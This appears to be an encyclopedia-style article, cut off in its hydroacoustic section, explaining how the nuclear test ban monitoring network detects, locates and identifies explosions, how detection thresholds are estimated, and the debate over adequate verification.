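# Detection thresholds of the nuclear test ban monitoring system and the debate over adequate verification

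## The treaty, its monitoring network and the meaning of a detection threshold

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 bans every nuclear explosion, anywhere and for any purpose, and a worldwide network of sensors monitors compliance. The ban covers explosions of any size, but the network cannot detect one so small that its signal is lost in the Earth's background noise. Governments and scientists have argued about this gap since the first test-ban talks of the late 1950s. It was one reason the United States Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999, and it drew renewed attention in 2026 amid American accusations that Russia and China had carried out tests.

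### What the treaty bans, and why it is not in force

Article I forbids each party to set off a nuclear explosion, for a weapon test or any other purpose, and requires it to prevent such explosions anywhere under its control. The article sets no minimum yield in the Centre for International Law's unofficial copy, *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (1996). Yield is the energy an explosion releases, usually measured in kilotons. A kiloton was originally the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT; the National Academy of Sciences' *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002) gives the modern definition, a trillion calories or 4.2 × 10¹² joules. The Hiroshima bomb released about 15 kilotons. The United States reads Article I as a "zero yield" ban, under which any self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction in a weapon experiment is a violation.

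Support for the treaty is close to universal. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization in Vienna counted 187 signatures and 178 ratifications in February (CTBTO, 2026), and 188 and 179 in a July fact sheet, after Tonga ratified on 7 July (CTBTO, 2026). The treaty is still not in force, because 44 particular states with nuclear technology, listed in an annex, must all ratify it first. It takes effect 180 days after the last of them does.

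Nine of the ratifications required for the treaty to enter into force are missing: those of China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed the treaty. Russia ratified it in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in November 2023. The political climate does not favour a quick change. The United States and Russia both threatened in late 2025 to resume testing, and President Donald Trump accused Russia and China of conducting tests, which both governments deny (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*).

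The treaty's sensors and data office already operate provisionally under a preparatory commission with nearly 300 staff and a budget of about $130 million a year. But the power to send inspectors to the site of a suspicious event will not exist until the treaty enters into force.

### The monitoring network

The treaty's network, the International Monitoring System (IMS), will consist of 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries when it is complete. Most stations are seismic, meaning they record vibrations in the ground. The 50 primary seismic stations send data to Vienna continuously. The 120 auxiliary seismic stations also record continuously but send only the segments requested. Many primary stations are arrays, groups of sensors spread over several square kilometres, which can detect weaker signals than a single instrument and show the direction they came from.

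The remaining stations cover the sea and the air. Half of the radionuclide stations are to measure radioactive xenon as well as particles, because xenon is a noble gas that reacts with almost nothing and is therefore hard to keep underground after a test. The certified totals below come from the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Certified facilities have met the organisation's technical specifications.

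| Type of facility | What it records | Planned | Certified, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | Ground vibrations, sent continuously | 50 | 45 |
| Auxiliary seismic | Ground vibrations, sent on request | 120 | 110 |
| Hydroacoustic | Sound waves in the ocean | 11 | 11 |
| Infrasound | Sound in the air too low for human hearing | 60 | 54 |
| Radionuclide | Radioactive particles in the air (and xenon at 40 stations) | 80 | 73 |
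| Laboratories | Samples from the radionuclide stations | 16 | 14 |
| Total | | 337 | 307 |

The number of certified facilities was still 307 in February 2026. It had reached 300 by the end of 2019, according to *CTBT International Monitoring System (IMS) Reaches the Milestone of 300 Certified Facilities*, so the net gain over six years was seven. The remaining facilities have the worst logistical and political problems, and work has not started at 13 of the planned station sites.

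The missing stations have a fairly small effect on seismic detection. *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), a National Research Council technical review for the US government, examined the network of late 2007, when 38 of the planned 50 primary stations were sending data. It estimated that completing the network would lower the detection threshold by only 0.1 or 0.2 magnitude units across Asia, much of Africa and the Indian Ocean, which means detecting explosions with yields about 20 to 37 percent smaller. The shortfall in noble-gas equipment is proportionally larger, with only 26 of the 40 planned xenon systems certified at the end of 2025.

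Each host state owns and runs the stations on its territory, so it could be tempted to falsify their data. To guard against this, the organisation authenticates and encrypts the data, fits stations with intrusion detectors, and sends everything over a dedicated communications system.

### One event's path to the capitals

When something shakes the ground under a remote mountain range, the waves reach the nearer primary stations within minutes, and the stations send their records to the International Data Centre (IDC), the office in Vienna that processes IMS data. Software there first examines each station's record separately and notes the time, strength and direction of every disturbance. Another program then groups signals from different stations that appear to share a source. This is difficult because more than 100 earthquakes large enough to matter occur on a typical day, and their waves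 overlap.

According to the CTBTO's *Waveform data processing and analysis*, computers issue a first list of events within an hour. A second list, within four hours, adds data from auxiliary stations and the slower infrasound signals, and a third, within six, adds data that arrived late. The computers produce all three lists before anyone has looked at the event.

Analysts then review the whole third list. They remove events that never happened, separate events that the software has merged, rejoin those it has split, and search the records for any it missed. The result is the Reviewed Event Bulletin. Qorbani, Wang and colleagues, in *25 Years of Seismic, Hydroacoustic, and Infrasound Data Analysis at the CTBTO*, counted 1.27 million events on the automatic lists between June 1999 and May 2023, and 760,000 in the reviewed bulletins. The automatic lists are fast, but a government that relied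 on them alone would be acting on many events that never happened.

Radioactive evidence takes longer to arrive than seismic waves. According to the CTBTO's *Data Processing at the International Data Centre*, particles or gas can take up to two weeks to drift from the source to a station, and collecting and measuring a sample adds two or three days. A state may therefore have to form a first opinion about an underground event from seismic waves alone.

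After the review, another program screens the bulletin and removes events with features typical of natural ones, such as great depth. The rest go to governments as a list of potentially suspicious events, although the program has not classified most of them. In the distribution that Villagrán, Mialle and Graham give for this step, the program screens out 32 percent of events as natural or otherwise harmless, and 14 percent do not qualify as harmless. Another 19 percent have too little data to classify, and the program does not consider the remaining 35 percent because their body-wave magnitude (a logarithmic measure of size, taken from waves that pass through the Earth's interior) is below 3.5. By the National Research Council committee's conversion, a magnitude of 3.5 corresponds to an unconcealed explosion of about 110 to 280 tons in hard rock. A smaller explosion may well appear in the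 bulletin, with a time and a place, without going through official screening.

### Detection, location, identification, attribution

The screening figures show why it is useful to distinguish four tasks. Detection means establishing that an event took place. Location means estimating where and when it happened, with a margin of error that seismologists usually draw as an ellipse on a map. Identification means deciding whether the event was an explosion, an earthquake or something else, such as a mine collapse. Attribution means naming the state responsible for a nuclear explosion.

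Success at one of these does not guarantee success at the next. On 16 August 1997 a small earthquake occurred under the Kara Sea, near Russia's old nuclear test site on Novaya Zemlya. The National Academy of Sciences recounts that stations detected it, but that identifying it as an earthquake required special study and data from outside the network. In the system's early period, one or two events a year needed this treatment. Identifying an event as an explosion does not show that it was nuclear, since mines use several million tons of chemical explosives a year. For a very small blast, confirming that it was nuclear would probably take radioactive debris or inspectors on the ground.

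Attribution is fairly easy for an underground test because the test leaves a fixed site on a country's territory. It is harder at sea, where a state could set off a device on a ship and the network might detect and locate the explosion without showing who was responsible. A country might also test its own design on another country's territory, and the physical evidence would then point to the host.

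Under the treaty, the CTBTO detects, locates and reports events, while member states are responsible for identification and attribution, a division that public discussion often misses. The IDC may give a state technical advice on request, but it does not declare that an event was a nuclear test or that a state violated the treaty. Even with the treaty in force, governments would still judge complaints about violations, through an Executive Council of 51 member states.

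Article IV allows states to supplement IMS data with their own monitoring tools, called "national technical means", provided that they respect international law. For the United States these include seismic stations, satellites with sensors for the flash of an explosion in the air or in space, and WC-135 aircraft that fly into a suspected plume to collect samples. The Air Force Technical Applications Center runs the American system, which the National Research Council judged superior to the IMS. The American system can concentrate on a few countries of concern, while the IMS has to cover the whole world more or less evenly.

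The weakness of national means is secrecy, because a government that cannot show its evidence will have trouble persuading others. This is one reason the committee valued the IMS as a common baseline that every member can examine. National means can also miss activity. In 1977 American intelligence missed apparent South African preparations for a test in the Kalahari desert, and the Soviet Union alerted the United States to them.

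### What a detection threshold is

A detection threshold is the smallest event that a network will record with a stated probability. For seismic events, the convention is a 90 percent chance of detection at three or more stations, because three give enough information to estimate the event's location. The threshold varies from place to place, so analysts present it as a contour map. A single threshold for the whole world is the highest value on that map.

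The same network can detect smaller explosions in some places than in others. Based on the stations working in 2007, the National Research Council committee estimated the primary seismic network's threshold at magnitude 3.8 worldwide and 3.4 for Asia, Europe and North Africa. The yield that corresponds to a given magnitude also depends on the rock. Old, hard rock, which carries seismic waves well, underlies all of North Korea, most of Russia and large areas of China. A magnitude of 3.4 there corresponds to an explosion of about 90 tons. In Iran and much of Turkey, where the ground absorbs more of the signal, the same magnitude corresponds to about 220 tons. At magnitude 3.8, the two yields are 220 and 560 tons. All of these yields are well below a kiloton, but the highest is about six times the lowest.

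The detection threshold also depends on the monitoring network. The committee estimated that global monitoring from great distances can detect explosions as small as about 200 tons, monitoring from within 1,600 kilometres about 20 tons, and instruments at the test site itself about 5 tons.

The stated probability is just as important, because the chance of detection falls gradually as explosions get smaller. Pierce Corden, who reviewed the committee's report in 2013, pointed out that a state monitoring the treaty wants a high probability of catching a small test, so it looks at the yield that would be detected 90 percent of the time. A state planning a secret test wants a high probability of escaping detection, so it has to consider a lower yield, where the chance of detection is something closer to 10 percent. Neither side can be confident about tests between those two yields. Repeated testing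 also raises the risk of being caught. If each test had an independent 10 percent chance of detection, the chance that at least one of five would be detected is about 41 percent.

All the yields given so far assume that the explosion is fully coupled, meaning that the device sits in close contact with the rock and sends out its full seismic signal. A state that wanted to hide a test would try to avoid full coupling, for instance by setting off the device in a large underground cavity. The threshold for fully coupled explosions therefore does not show how large a test such a state could hide.

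The claim that "the system detects one kiloton" is incomplete, and informed people have meant different things by it. In 2002 the National Academy of Sciences panel expected the finished network to detect and identify explosions of at least one kiloton with high confidence in all environments, assuming no attempt at evasion. By 2012 the National Research Council committee put the detection threshold for fully coupled explosions well below one kiloton everywhere. The same committee also found that a tester trying to hide an explosion, even in a cavity, would have to keep it below one kiloton to limit the risk of detection by the IMS and other open networks to 10 percent.

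The current official figure is different again. In the February statement from the CTBTO, its executive secretary, Robert Floyd, said that the IMS can identify events consistent with nuclear explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. This figure is for identification, and Floyd did not specify a place or a probability. The statement concerned two very small seismic events in western China on 22 June 2020, both far below 500 tonnes. The network had detected and located both, but Floyd said that what they were could not be established with confidence from the data.

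## How seismic stations detect an explosion and tell it from an earthquake

An underground explosion squeezes the rock around it, which sends out seismic waves. Seismometers, which measure tiny movements of the ground, can detect these waves thousands of kilometres away. Earthquakes produce the same kinds of wave in different proportions, which is how seismologists tell the two apart.

### Seismic waves, near and far

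P ("primary") waves arrive first. They push and pull the rock along their direction of travel, as sound does in air. S ("secondary") waves shake the rock sideways and travel at about 60 percent of the speed of P waves. Both pass through the Earth's interior, so seismologists call them body waves. Surface waves travel along the Earth's surface and arrive last.

An explosion pushes outward in all directions at once, which makes P waves efficiently. In a typical earthquake, two masses of rock slide past each other, which makes relatively strong S waves and surface waves. Some S waves always appear from an explosion too, because it cracks the rock and its waves scatter on the way to the station.

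The delay between the P and S waves increases with distance, so it gives a rough distance to the source. If P waves travel at 8 kilometres a second, a station 800 kilometres away records them after 100 seconds and the S waves about 67 seconds later.

Distance also determines which waves a station can use. The National Research Council committee puts the boundary between regional and distant (or "teleseismic") recording at about 1,600 kilometres. Teleseismic waves travel deep into the Earth, where the rock is fairly uniform, and lose little strength between about 2,500 and 9,000 kilometres. Stations outside the Soviet Union could therefore monitor its tests, and most monitoring before the 1990s relied on these waves. They were good enough to verify compliance with the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, an American-Soviet agreement that limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. Distant stations may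 still detect an explosion of less than a kiloton, but they will probably not record enough to identify it.

Regional waves travel through the crust and the top of the mantle. They keep their high frequencies, which carry more information about the source, but they also cross the planet's most complicated geology, so the same explosion can look quite different at two nearby stations. Seismologists therefore have to calibrate each region before they can trust its recordings. Where they have done so, regional data have improved sensitivity by as much as a factor of ten over large parts of the continents. The gain also depended on politics. The National Research Council committee noted that data are now available from stations in Russia, Kazakhstan, Mongolia, China and much of the Middle East, close to the places the United States most wants to watch.

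### Background noise and arrays

Wind, ocean waves and machinery keep the ground constantly moving, and a weak signal disappears in this background noise. The noise differs between stations and changes over time. The CTBTO (2022) reports that the IDC calculates the noise level four times a day for every sensor that sends data continuously. Wind turbines are a growing source of noise, and the British government has restricted new wind farms near the Eskdalemuir array in Scotland to protect its recordings.

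Seismologists commonly count a signal as a detection only if it is at least three times as strong as the noise. Each whole unit of magnitude represents a tenfold difference in wave amplitude, so a factor of three is about half a unit.

Large earthquakes also add noise, which can reduce the stations' sensitivity for tens of minutes. On 7 July 2001 an earthquake of body-wave magnitude (mb) 5.7 struck near the coast of Peru. The Norwegian seismological institute NORSAR calculated its effect in *Estimating global and regional IMS detection capability* (2002). Within minutes, the magnitude of the smallest event the primary stations could detect had risen by more than one unit across South America and nearby areas, and by 1.9 units close to the epicentre. A single threshold for a place is an average over quiet and noisy periods.

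An array reduces the noise by combining many sensors. A wave from a given direction reaches them one after another, with delays that depend on the direction and on how steeply the wave arrives. In beam forming, a computer shifts the records to cancel these delays and averages the shifted records. The aligned signal keeps its strength, while the noise, which differs from sensor to sensor, partly cancels. If the noise at each sensor is independent, averaging over N sensors reduces it by a factor of the square root of N, so an array of 25 sensors would have a fifth of the noise of a single instrument and could detect events about 0.7 magnitude units smaller. The delays also give the wave's direction.

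NORSAR's *Detection Capability of IMS Primary and Auxiliary Seismic Stations* (2009) ranks the primary stations by their ability to detect distant events. Of the best 16, 15 are arrays, and two arrays in central Australia lead the list. The other, a station in the Central African Republic, had sent no data since January 2003. Arrays spread over a very wide area do less well with regional events, because high-frequency waves change shape between sensors and no longer line up.

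Every station also has bright spots, places from which it receives unusually strong signals because the Earth's structure focuses the waves. For example, the NORES array in Norway was exceptionally good at recording explosions at the Soviet test site in eastern Kazakhstan. A station with a mediocre ranking can therefore be the most valuable for monitoring a particular country.

### From scattered signals to a place on the map

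A good station may detect hundreds of signals a day, many of them from small local disturbances that no other station records. To group the signals that share a source, the IDC's computers in principle use trial and error. They pick a possible place and time for an event, calculate when its waves should have reached each station, and look for signals at those times. With enough signals and candidate places, some false matches are inevitable.

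Kværna, Ringdal and Given, from NORSAR and the CTBTO, investigated a way to reduce false matches between signals from different stations by using the strength of each signal and each station's known probability of detecting an event. If two mediocre stations seem to have recorded an event but a very sensitive one nearby recorded nothing, the match is probably a coincidence. A missing signal is useful evidence only if the station was working and its noise level at the time is known.

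Once the computer has a set of matching signals, it calculates the event's latitude, longitude, depth and origin time. It starts with a trial solution, compares the predicted arrival times with the recorded ones, and adjusts the solution until the differences are as small as possible. An error ellipse around the estimated location should contain the true location with a stated probability, often 90 percent.

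The estimated location is subject to both measurement error and model error. Measurement error arises because a weak wave rises gradually out of the noise, which makes its arrival hard to time exactly. For a wave travelling at 8 kilometres a second, a timing error of one second amounts to 8 kilometres. Model error comes from imperfect knowledge of how fast waves travel through different rocks. Adding stations reduces measurement error but may not reduce model error, because the waves from one area may all travel slightly faster or slower than expected for the same reason. An ordinary confidence ellipse accounts only for measurement error, so it can be small and still lie in the wrong place. The IDC also tries to allow for model error in the ellipses in its bulletins.

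The best remedy is to calibrate the model with events whose true position is known, such as announced chemical explosions. These are rare and unevenly spread, so seismologists also use well-located earthquakes. By 2012 they could use new models of Eurasia, built from the records of many earthquakes, to locate even small events to within 1,000 square kilometres, the largest area the treaty would allow inspectors to search. A circle of that area has a radius of about 18 kilometres.

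An earthquake can cause a diplomatic problem if its location is poorly determined. In 1992 a magnitude 2.7 earthquake occurred near Russia's test site on Novaya Zemlya, and the 90 percent confidence area for its location included the site. News reports suggested a possible nuclear test, but later studies established that it was an earthquake.

### Converting magnitude into yield

To calculate body-wave magnitude, analysts measure the height of the P wave in its first few seconds at each station, divide it by the wave's period, take the logarithm and correct for distance and depth. The event's magnitude is the average of the station values. For small events, a simple average would be too high because the stations that detect them are mostly those where the wave happened to be strong. The IDC therefore also calculates magnitudes with a statistical method that includes the noise levels at stations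 that detected nothing.

The National Research Council committee converts magnitude into yield with a formula that seismologists derived from past nuclear tests:

mb = A + B log₁₀(Y)

Y is the yield in kilotons. Since the logarithm of 1 is zero, A is the magnitude of a one-kiloton explosion. Its value depends mainly on how well P waves travel from the site. In eastern Kazakhstan, northern India and at Lop Nor, the Chinese test site, A is 4.45. In Nevada, where the rock below absorbs more of the signal, it is 4.05. At the main Russian site on Novaya Zemlya, it is 4.30.

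B is the slope, the rate at which magnitude rises with yield. It is 0.75 for most past tests above about one kiloton, because testers buried larger devices more deeply to keep the radioactivity underground. The weight of the overlying rock resists the explosion more strongly at greater depth, so the signal grows more slowly than the yield. A tenfold increase in yield makes the P wave about 5.6 times larger, compared with ten times larger for explosions at the same depth, where B is 1.0.

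Very small tests need the second slope. Following the 0.75 line down to a few tons would mean assuming that a tester would bury a tiny device at a very shallow depth, where it could easily vent or leave a visible crater. A careful tester would probably go at least as deep as for a one-kiloton test. The committee therefore used B = 1.0 for magnitudes below 4. For a magnitude of 3.8 in a region where waves travel well, the calculation is:

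log₁₀(Y) = 3.8 − 4.45 = −0.65, so Y = 0.22 kilotons

With Nevada's value of A, the logarithm of the yield is −0.25, so the yield is 0.56 kilotons. Because the two values of A differ by 0.4, the yield at any given magnitude is 2.5 times larger in regions like Nevada than in the other kind of region.

The yield estimate also depends on the slope. With B = 0.75, a magnitude of 3.8 in the first region would correspond to only 0.14 kilotons, which would make the network look more sensitive, but the committee chose the more cautious figure. All such conversions become less certain below one kiloton, because few past tests of known yield are available to check them against and a tester can more easily alter the surroundings of a small device.

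### How small an event can the network detect?

The table uses the formula above, with a slope of 1.0, to convert four recent estimates of the network's capability that seem inconsistent at first. The yields are for fully coupled explosions.

| Estimate | Basis | Magnitude (mb) | Yield where waves travel well | Yield where they travel poorly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Research Council, whole world | Statistical model, stations of 2007 | 3.8 | 220 tons | 560 tons |
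| National Research Council, Asia, Europe and North Africa | Same model | 3.4 | 90 tons | 220 tons |
| Gaebler and Ceranna | Noise measured in 2013 | About 4.0 | 350 tons | 890 tons |
| Pennington and Price | Detections of past earthquakes, 2004–2015 | 4.0 in most of the world | 350 tons | 890 tons |
| CTBTO, February 2026 | Statement by its executive secretary | 4.15 or 3.75, depending on region | About 500 tons | About 500 tons |

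The map in the National Research Council's report came from Tormod Kværna and Frode Ringdal at NORSAR. They calculated the threshold for each place from statistical models of the noise at each station and the strength of the signals reaching it. NORSAR itself pointed out that maps of this kind do not show what happens when a large earthquake drowns out other signals or a key station breaks down. This map also made no allowance for the stations' bright spots.

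In *Detection capability of the IMS seismic network in 2013*, Gaebler and Ceranna calculated how large an event at each point on the globe would have to be for its P wave to reach three times the average measured noise at three stations. The result for the primary network was about mb 4.0, with better detection in the northern hemisphere, which has more stations. They found no significant change with the time of day or the season. Their basic calculation left out waves recorded more than 120 degrees from the event, a third of the way round the globe. Adding waves that pass through the Earth's core, which are particularly strong at around 145 degrees, improved the result considerably, mostly in the south. They described their estimate as conservative after comparing it with events in the IDC's bulletin.

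A third approach is to check what the stations have actually detected. In *Evaluation of the International Monitoring Systems Detection Capability*, Pennington and Price (2025) took a list of earthquakes from the International Seismological Centre, which collects reports from networks worldwide. The list includes many earthquakes that the IDC missed. For each station, they calculated what share of earthquakes it detected at each magnitude and distance. They then combined these shares into a threshold for each place, using the same three-station, 90 percent standard. In *Empirical Evaluation of the International Monitoring Systems Detection Capability*, they reported a threshold of magnitude 4.0 for most of the world.

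This method tests the analysts as well as the instruments, because it counts a signal only if an analyst accepted it and it appeared in the final catalogue. Analysts often leave out signals that the station recorded, so Pennington and Price also call their figure conservative. Including the auxiliary stations made little difference to the places with the highest thresholds. The IDC searches for new events only in data from the primary stations and uses the auxiliary ones afterwards to improve the location, so a signal from a sensitive auxiliary station is not enough to identify a new event.

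Counting only successful detections would make a station seem more sensitive than it is. NORSAR estimated an average detection threshold of magnitude 3.55 for events in one part of China, using only those that its ARCES array in northern Norway had detected. The estimate rose to 3.67 when NORSAR included the events that the array had missed.

Magnitudes from different catalogues are also difficult to compare. For earthquakes, the US Geological Survey's body-wave magnitudes are about 0.45 units higher than the IDC's. A threshold of 4.0 on the Survey's scale would be about 3.55 on the IDC's, which would remove most of the apparent gap between the catalogue-based estimate and the National Research Council's regional figure.

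The CTBTO's own figure of about 500 tonnes is a yield, so the corresponding magnitude depends on the region. It is about 4.15 at a site like Lop Nor and 3.75 at one like Nevada, a range that includes the other worldwide estimates. The organisation has not used the figure consistently. On 6 February, the CTBTO (2026) said that the network could detect explosions of that size, but eleven days later it used the same number for identification. In April, Robert Floyd told reporters that the organisation was "way less confident" below 500 tonnes, according to the Kurdish news outlet Rudaw.

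The worldwide estimates agree more closely than they seem to, because the difference between magnitudes 3.8 and 4.0 is a factor of 1.6 in yield, less than the factor of 2.5 between the two kinds of geology. None of the studies supports the claim that the network cannot detect explosions below one kiloton, or the claim that it can reliably detect explosions of a few tens of tons everywhere.

At a few well-known sites, though, seismologists can detect explosions of that size. NORSAR developed a method for continuously monitoring a single site with several arrays. For each moment when an explosion might have occurred on Novaya Zemlya, a computer checks four arrays in Norway, Finland and Spitsbergen for a P wave at the time it should reach each one, and gives most weight to the quietest array. On 9 February 1998, the noise at the individual arrays corresponded to magnitudes between 2.2 and 2.9,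 but for most of the day the combined network could have detected an event of about magnitude 1.8. During one distant earthquake, this threshold rose to 3.1 for about ten minutes.

The National Research Council committee's seismologists used longer periods of such data to estimate a threshold of magnitude 2.0 to 2.5, or about 5 to 15 tons, for Novaya Zemlya. The published studies supported a threshold of magnitude 2.8, or about 20 tons, for Lop Nor. The treaty's network cannot match the Novaya Zemlya figure, because the sensitive Spitsbergen array is only an auxiliary station. These low thresholds also apply only to known test sites with good stations nearby, and a state could test somewhere else.

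### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

Depth is the simplest clue. Drilling limits how far down anyone can place a nuclear device, so an event that is definitely more than about 10 kilometres deep is very unlikely to be an explosion. Part of the P wave travels up from the source, reflects off the surface and arrives slightly after the direct wave. Analysts can work out the depth from the delay, and arrays are good at picking out the reflection. Depth is a useful clue near Lop Nor, where all the earthquakes with well-determined depths were at least 5 kilometres down, but it is less helpful near the Nevada test site, where many earthquakes are shallower.

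The direction of the first movement can also rule out an explosion. An explosion pushes the ground outward in all directions, so the first movement at every station should be upward. An earthquake pushes in some directions and pulls in others. Seismologists proposed this test in the 1950s, but it gave disappointing results at distant stations, which sample only a narrow range of directions from the source. Researchers have since revived it using closer stations. At Urumqi, about 250 kilometres from Lop Nor, they examined 20 events and found that 7 began with a clear downward movement, so those 7 were earthquakes.

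The classic test compares the size of the surface waves with that of the body waves. Analysts measure the surface-wave magnitude, Ms, from waves with periods of around 20 seconds. For the same body-wave magnitude, a shallow earthquake usually has a larger Ms than an explosion. In one comparison published by the National Academies, an earthquake at Yucca Mountain in Nevada produced a surface wave about ten times as large as that from a nuclear explosion, although their short-period waves were similar.

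This test works from long distances, but the surface waves from small events are often too weak to measure above the noise. Selby (2015), in *Towards a physical understanding of the mb:Ms Event Screening Criterion*, noted that the test is based on experience with past events and that scientists still do not fully understand why it works. It may therefore fail at a new test site.

For small explosions, seismologists now rely mainly on the ratio of P waves to S waves at high frequencies, often around 6 to 8 cycles a second. Explosions have stronger P waves and weaker S waves than nearby earthquakes. The ratio changes as the waves travel, so researchers first correct for distance and for the size of the event. The Kara Sea earthquake of August 1997 differs clearly from the Novaya Zemlya nuclear tests on this measure. At Lop Nor, the ratios were higher for 6 nuclear explosions than for most,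 but not all, of the 27 earthquakes compared with them, so the ratio alone will sometimes leave doubt.

Seismologists can also fit a model of the forces at the source to the whole seismic record. The fitted forces show whether rock slid along a fault, burst outward or collapsed. Seismologists do this routinely worldwide for events above about magnitude 5.0, and special studies have done it for events as small as magnitude 4.0 near Lop Nor and 3.3 in Nevada.

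In difficult cases, analysts can combine several methods. An event of magnitude 4.3 near Lop Nor on 13 March 2003 was hard to identify from distant stations. Researchers then found a low P/S ratio, a downward first movement, reflections showing its depth, and a force pattern typical of an earthquake. Some surface-wave measurements also indicated an earthquake. The National Research Council committee counted fewer than one remaining "problem event" a year.

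Where S waves travel well, an event large enough to detect is usually large enough to identify. This is because the usual detection standard requires three stations, while one or two nearby stations may be enough to measure a good P/S ratio. In parts of the Middle East, the ground absorbs S waves more than P waves, so identification may require a larger event. The committee wanted more research on how much larger the event would need to be.

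### The North Korean tests and the screening rule

The IDC's automatic screening program is much less thorough than a special study. It uses tests based on an event's depth, a comparison of its surface waves with its body waves, and underwater sound, and it removes the event if any one test classes it as natural. Villagrán, Mialle and Graham report in *Statistical Comparison between the SSEB and the REB* that the program also calculates a regional P/S score but does not use it, because the member states' technical working group decided that it might lead the program to screen out a real explosion. The program therefore leaves out the evidence that specialists find most useful for small events. It also lacks the data to reach any result for 38 percent of events between magnitude 3.5 and 4.

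North Korea's first two nuclear tests exposed a flaw in the surface-wave criterion. At the time, the program drew a line at Ms = 1.25 mb − 2.2 and screened out events as earthquakes if they lay above it by more than the margin of error. The test of May 2009 had an mb of 4.5, for which the line gives an Ms of about 3.4. Its measured Ms was 3.6, on the earthquake side of the line, and the program kept it only because the difference was within the margin of error. The 2006 test had come similarly close to being screened out, and according to CTBTO's *Verification science* it was one of ten events that day that the program did not screen out.

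The margin may have been partly due to chance. In *Re-examination of Surface Wave Magnitude Estimates for the North Korean Event*, Koch looked for surface waves from the 2009 test that the IDC had not measured and found seven more usable stations in its network. Most of them gave high values, which raised the average Ms over the network stations he used to 3.74. Koch concluded that the program might well have screened out the test with those measurements. Most of the high values came from stations to the west and north-west, so either the explosion sent out more energy in that direction or the rock there carried it unusually well.

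Governments would still have known about the test, because it was in the full bulletin and regional P/S ratios clearly showed that both tests were explosions. But the near miss involved an explosion of a few kilotons, far above the detection threshold.

The IDC changed the surface-wave rule in 2010. Villagrán and colleagues report that the share of events that the program examined but could not screen out rose from 3.9 percent in 2009 to 10.0 percent in 2010, and stayed between 12 and 15 percent from 2011 onward. The new rule may not explain the whole increase, since the share of events with too little data fell over the same period. Either way, more events now need human judgement. In 2024, 14.4 percent of the 34,849 events in the bulletin fell into this category, or about 14 a day.

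### The cost of looking for smaller events

Small earthquakes are far more common than large ones. About 21 seismic events a day worldwide exceed magnitude 4.0 on the IDC's scale, and the number grows roughly tenfold each time that threshold drops by one unit. The table extends this rule to lower thresholds. The lowest, 2.75, is the magnitude an American official gave for the disputed June 2020 event in China, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*.

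| Magnitude (mb) | Yield where waves travel well | Yield where they travel poorly | Events a day above this magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 350 tons | 890 tons | 21 |
| 3.8 | 220 tons | 560 tons | 33 |
| 3.4 | 90 tons | 220 tons | 84 |
| 2.75 | 20 tons | 50 tons | About 370 |

From the first row to the last, the yield falls by a factor of almost 18 and the number of events rises by the same factor. At 370 events a day, analysts would have about 136,000 a year to examine, nearly four times as many as the IDC's bulletin contained in 2024. Mine blasts would also make up more of the total, and a high P/S ratio would not distinguish them from a small nuclear test.

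Some regions have far more earthquakes to rule out than others. North Korea has a magnitude 4 earthquake only once every few years, so an event of that size there attracts attention immediately. Iran has about one a week, though these frequent earthquakes also provide plenty of data for calibrating monitoring in the region.

Better statistics and machine learning could take over some of this work. A team led by Mark Hoggard at the Australian National University developed a statistical method that correctly classified 99 percent of explosions and 98 percent of earthquakes in a test set from the western United States, according to the science magazine Eos. A press release on Newswise reports that the previous success rate for 140 known American explosions was 82 percent, and that the new method also identified all six North Korean tests.

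Even a 2 percent error rate for earthquakes can produce many false alarms if there are enough earthquakes. At 21 events a day, nearly all of them earthquakes, it would produce a false alarm about every two or three days. At 370 a day, it would produce about seven false alarms daily, or 2,700 a year. Analysts could dismiss many of these, but only after checking depth or other evidence. The true error rate for very small events could also be higher, because the American test data include decades of well-recorded explosions in Nevada, and most of the world has nothing comparable.

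Machine learning programs need many known explosions to learn from, but examples are scarce and most nuclear tests took place at a handful of sites. If records from one site appear in both the training data and the test data, the program may learn to recognise the site and then seem better at recognising explosions than it is. *Global and Regional Explosion Discrimination* (2025), a presentation on models that use features of the P wave such as its main frequency and how quickly it fades, guards against this by splitting the training and test data according to source location or individual test.

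In *Earthquake-Nuclear-Explosion Discrimination Using Discrete Wavelet Transform Machine Learning (DWTML) Supervised Techniques*, Elkhouly (2025) split each signal into short wave patterns of different frequencies before classifying it, aiming to replace slow manual work. Weed, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Classifying Seismic Events*, applied neural networks and older machine-learning methods to earthquakes, explosions and rarer events, and concluded that such models could classify events accurately in real time. For treaty monitoring, the most useful measure of these systems would be how many false alarms they produce per day at magnitudes near 3, at sites absent from their training data. A high score on a balanced collection of well-recorded events is a poor guide to that number.

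## How explosions under water and in the air are detected

An explosion in the sea or the atmosphere sends much of its energy into the surrounding water or air as sound. The IMS's hydroacoustic network can detect an explosion of less than a ton in most of the open ocean, while an explosion in the air may have to reach several hundred tons for the infrasound network to detect it.

### The deep sound channel

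Seawater gets colder with depth, which slows sound down. Deeper still, the temperature hardly changes but the pressure keeps rising, which speeds sound up again. Sound therefore travels slowest in a layer in between, about a kilometre down in much of the ocean. Sound waves bend towards slower water, so a wave that leaves this layer at a shallow angle curves back into it. Oceanographers call the layer the SOFAR (sound fixing and ranging) channel.

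Sound in the channel spreads sideways but hardly upward or downward, so it weakens much more slowly with distance than it would in open water. It also mostly misses the surface and the seabed, which would scatter and absorb it. Low-frequency sound can therefore cross an ocean. According to the CTBTO, this is why 11 stations are enough for the whole world. At about 1.5 kilometres a second, the sound takes a little over an hour to travel 6,000 kilometres.

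Six of the stations use underwater microphones called hydrophones, which hang in the channel in groups of three. Each group forms a triangle about two kilometres wide, and the differences in when a sound reaches each hydrophone show where it came from. Most of these stations have one group on each side of an island, because the island would block sound from the far side. Cables carry the signals ashore. CTBTO's *HA08 North repaired* describes a group near Diego Garcia, in the Indian Ocean, that lies 1,200 metres down at the end of a 215-kilometre cable.

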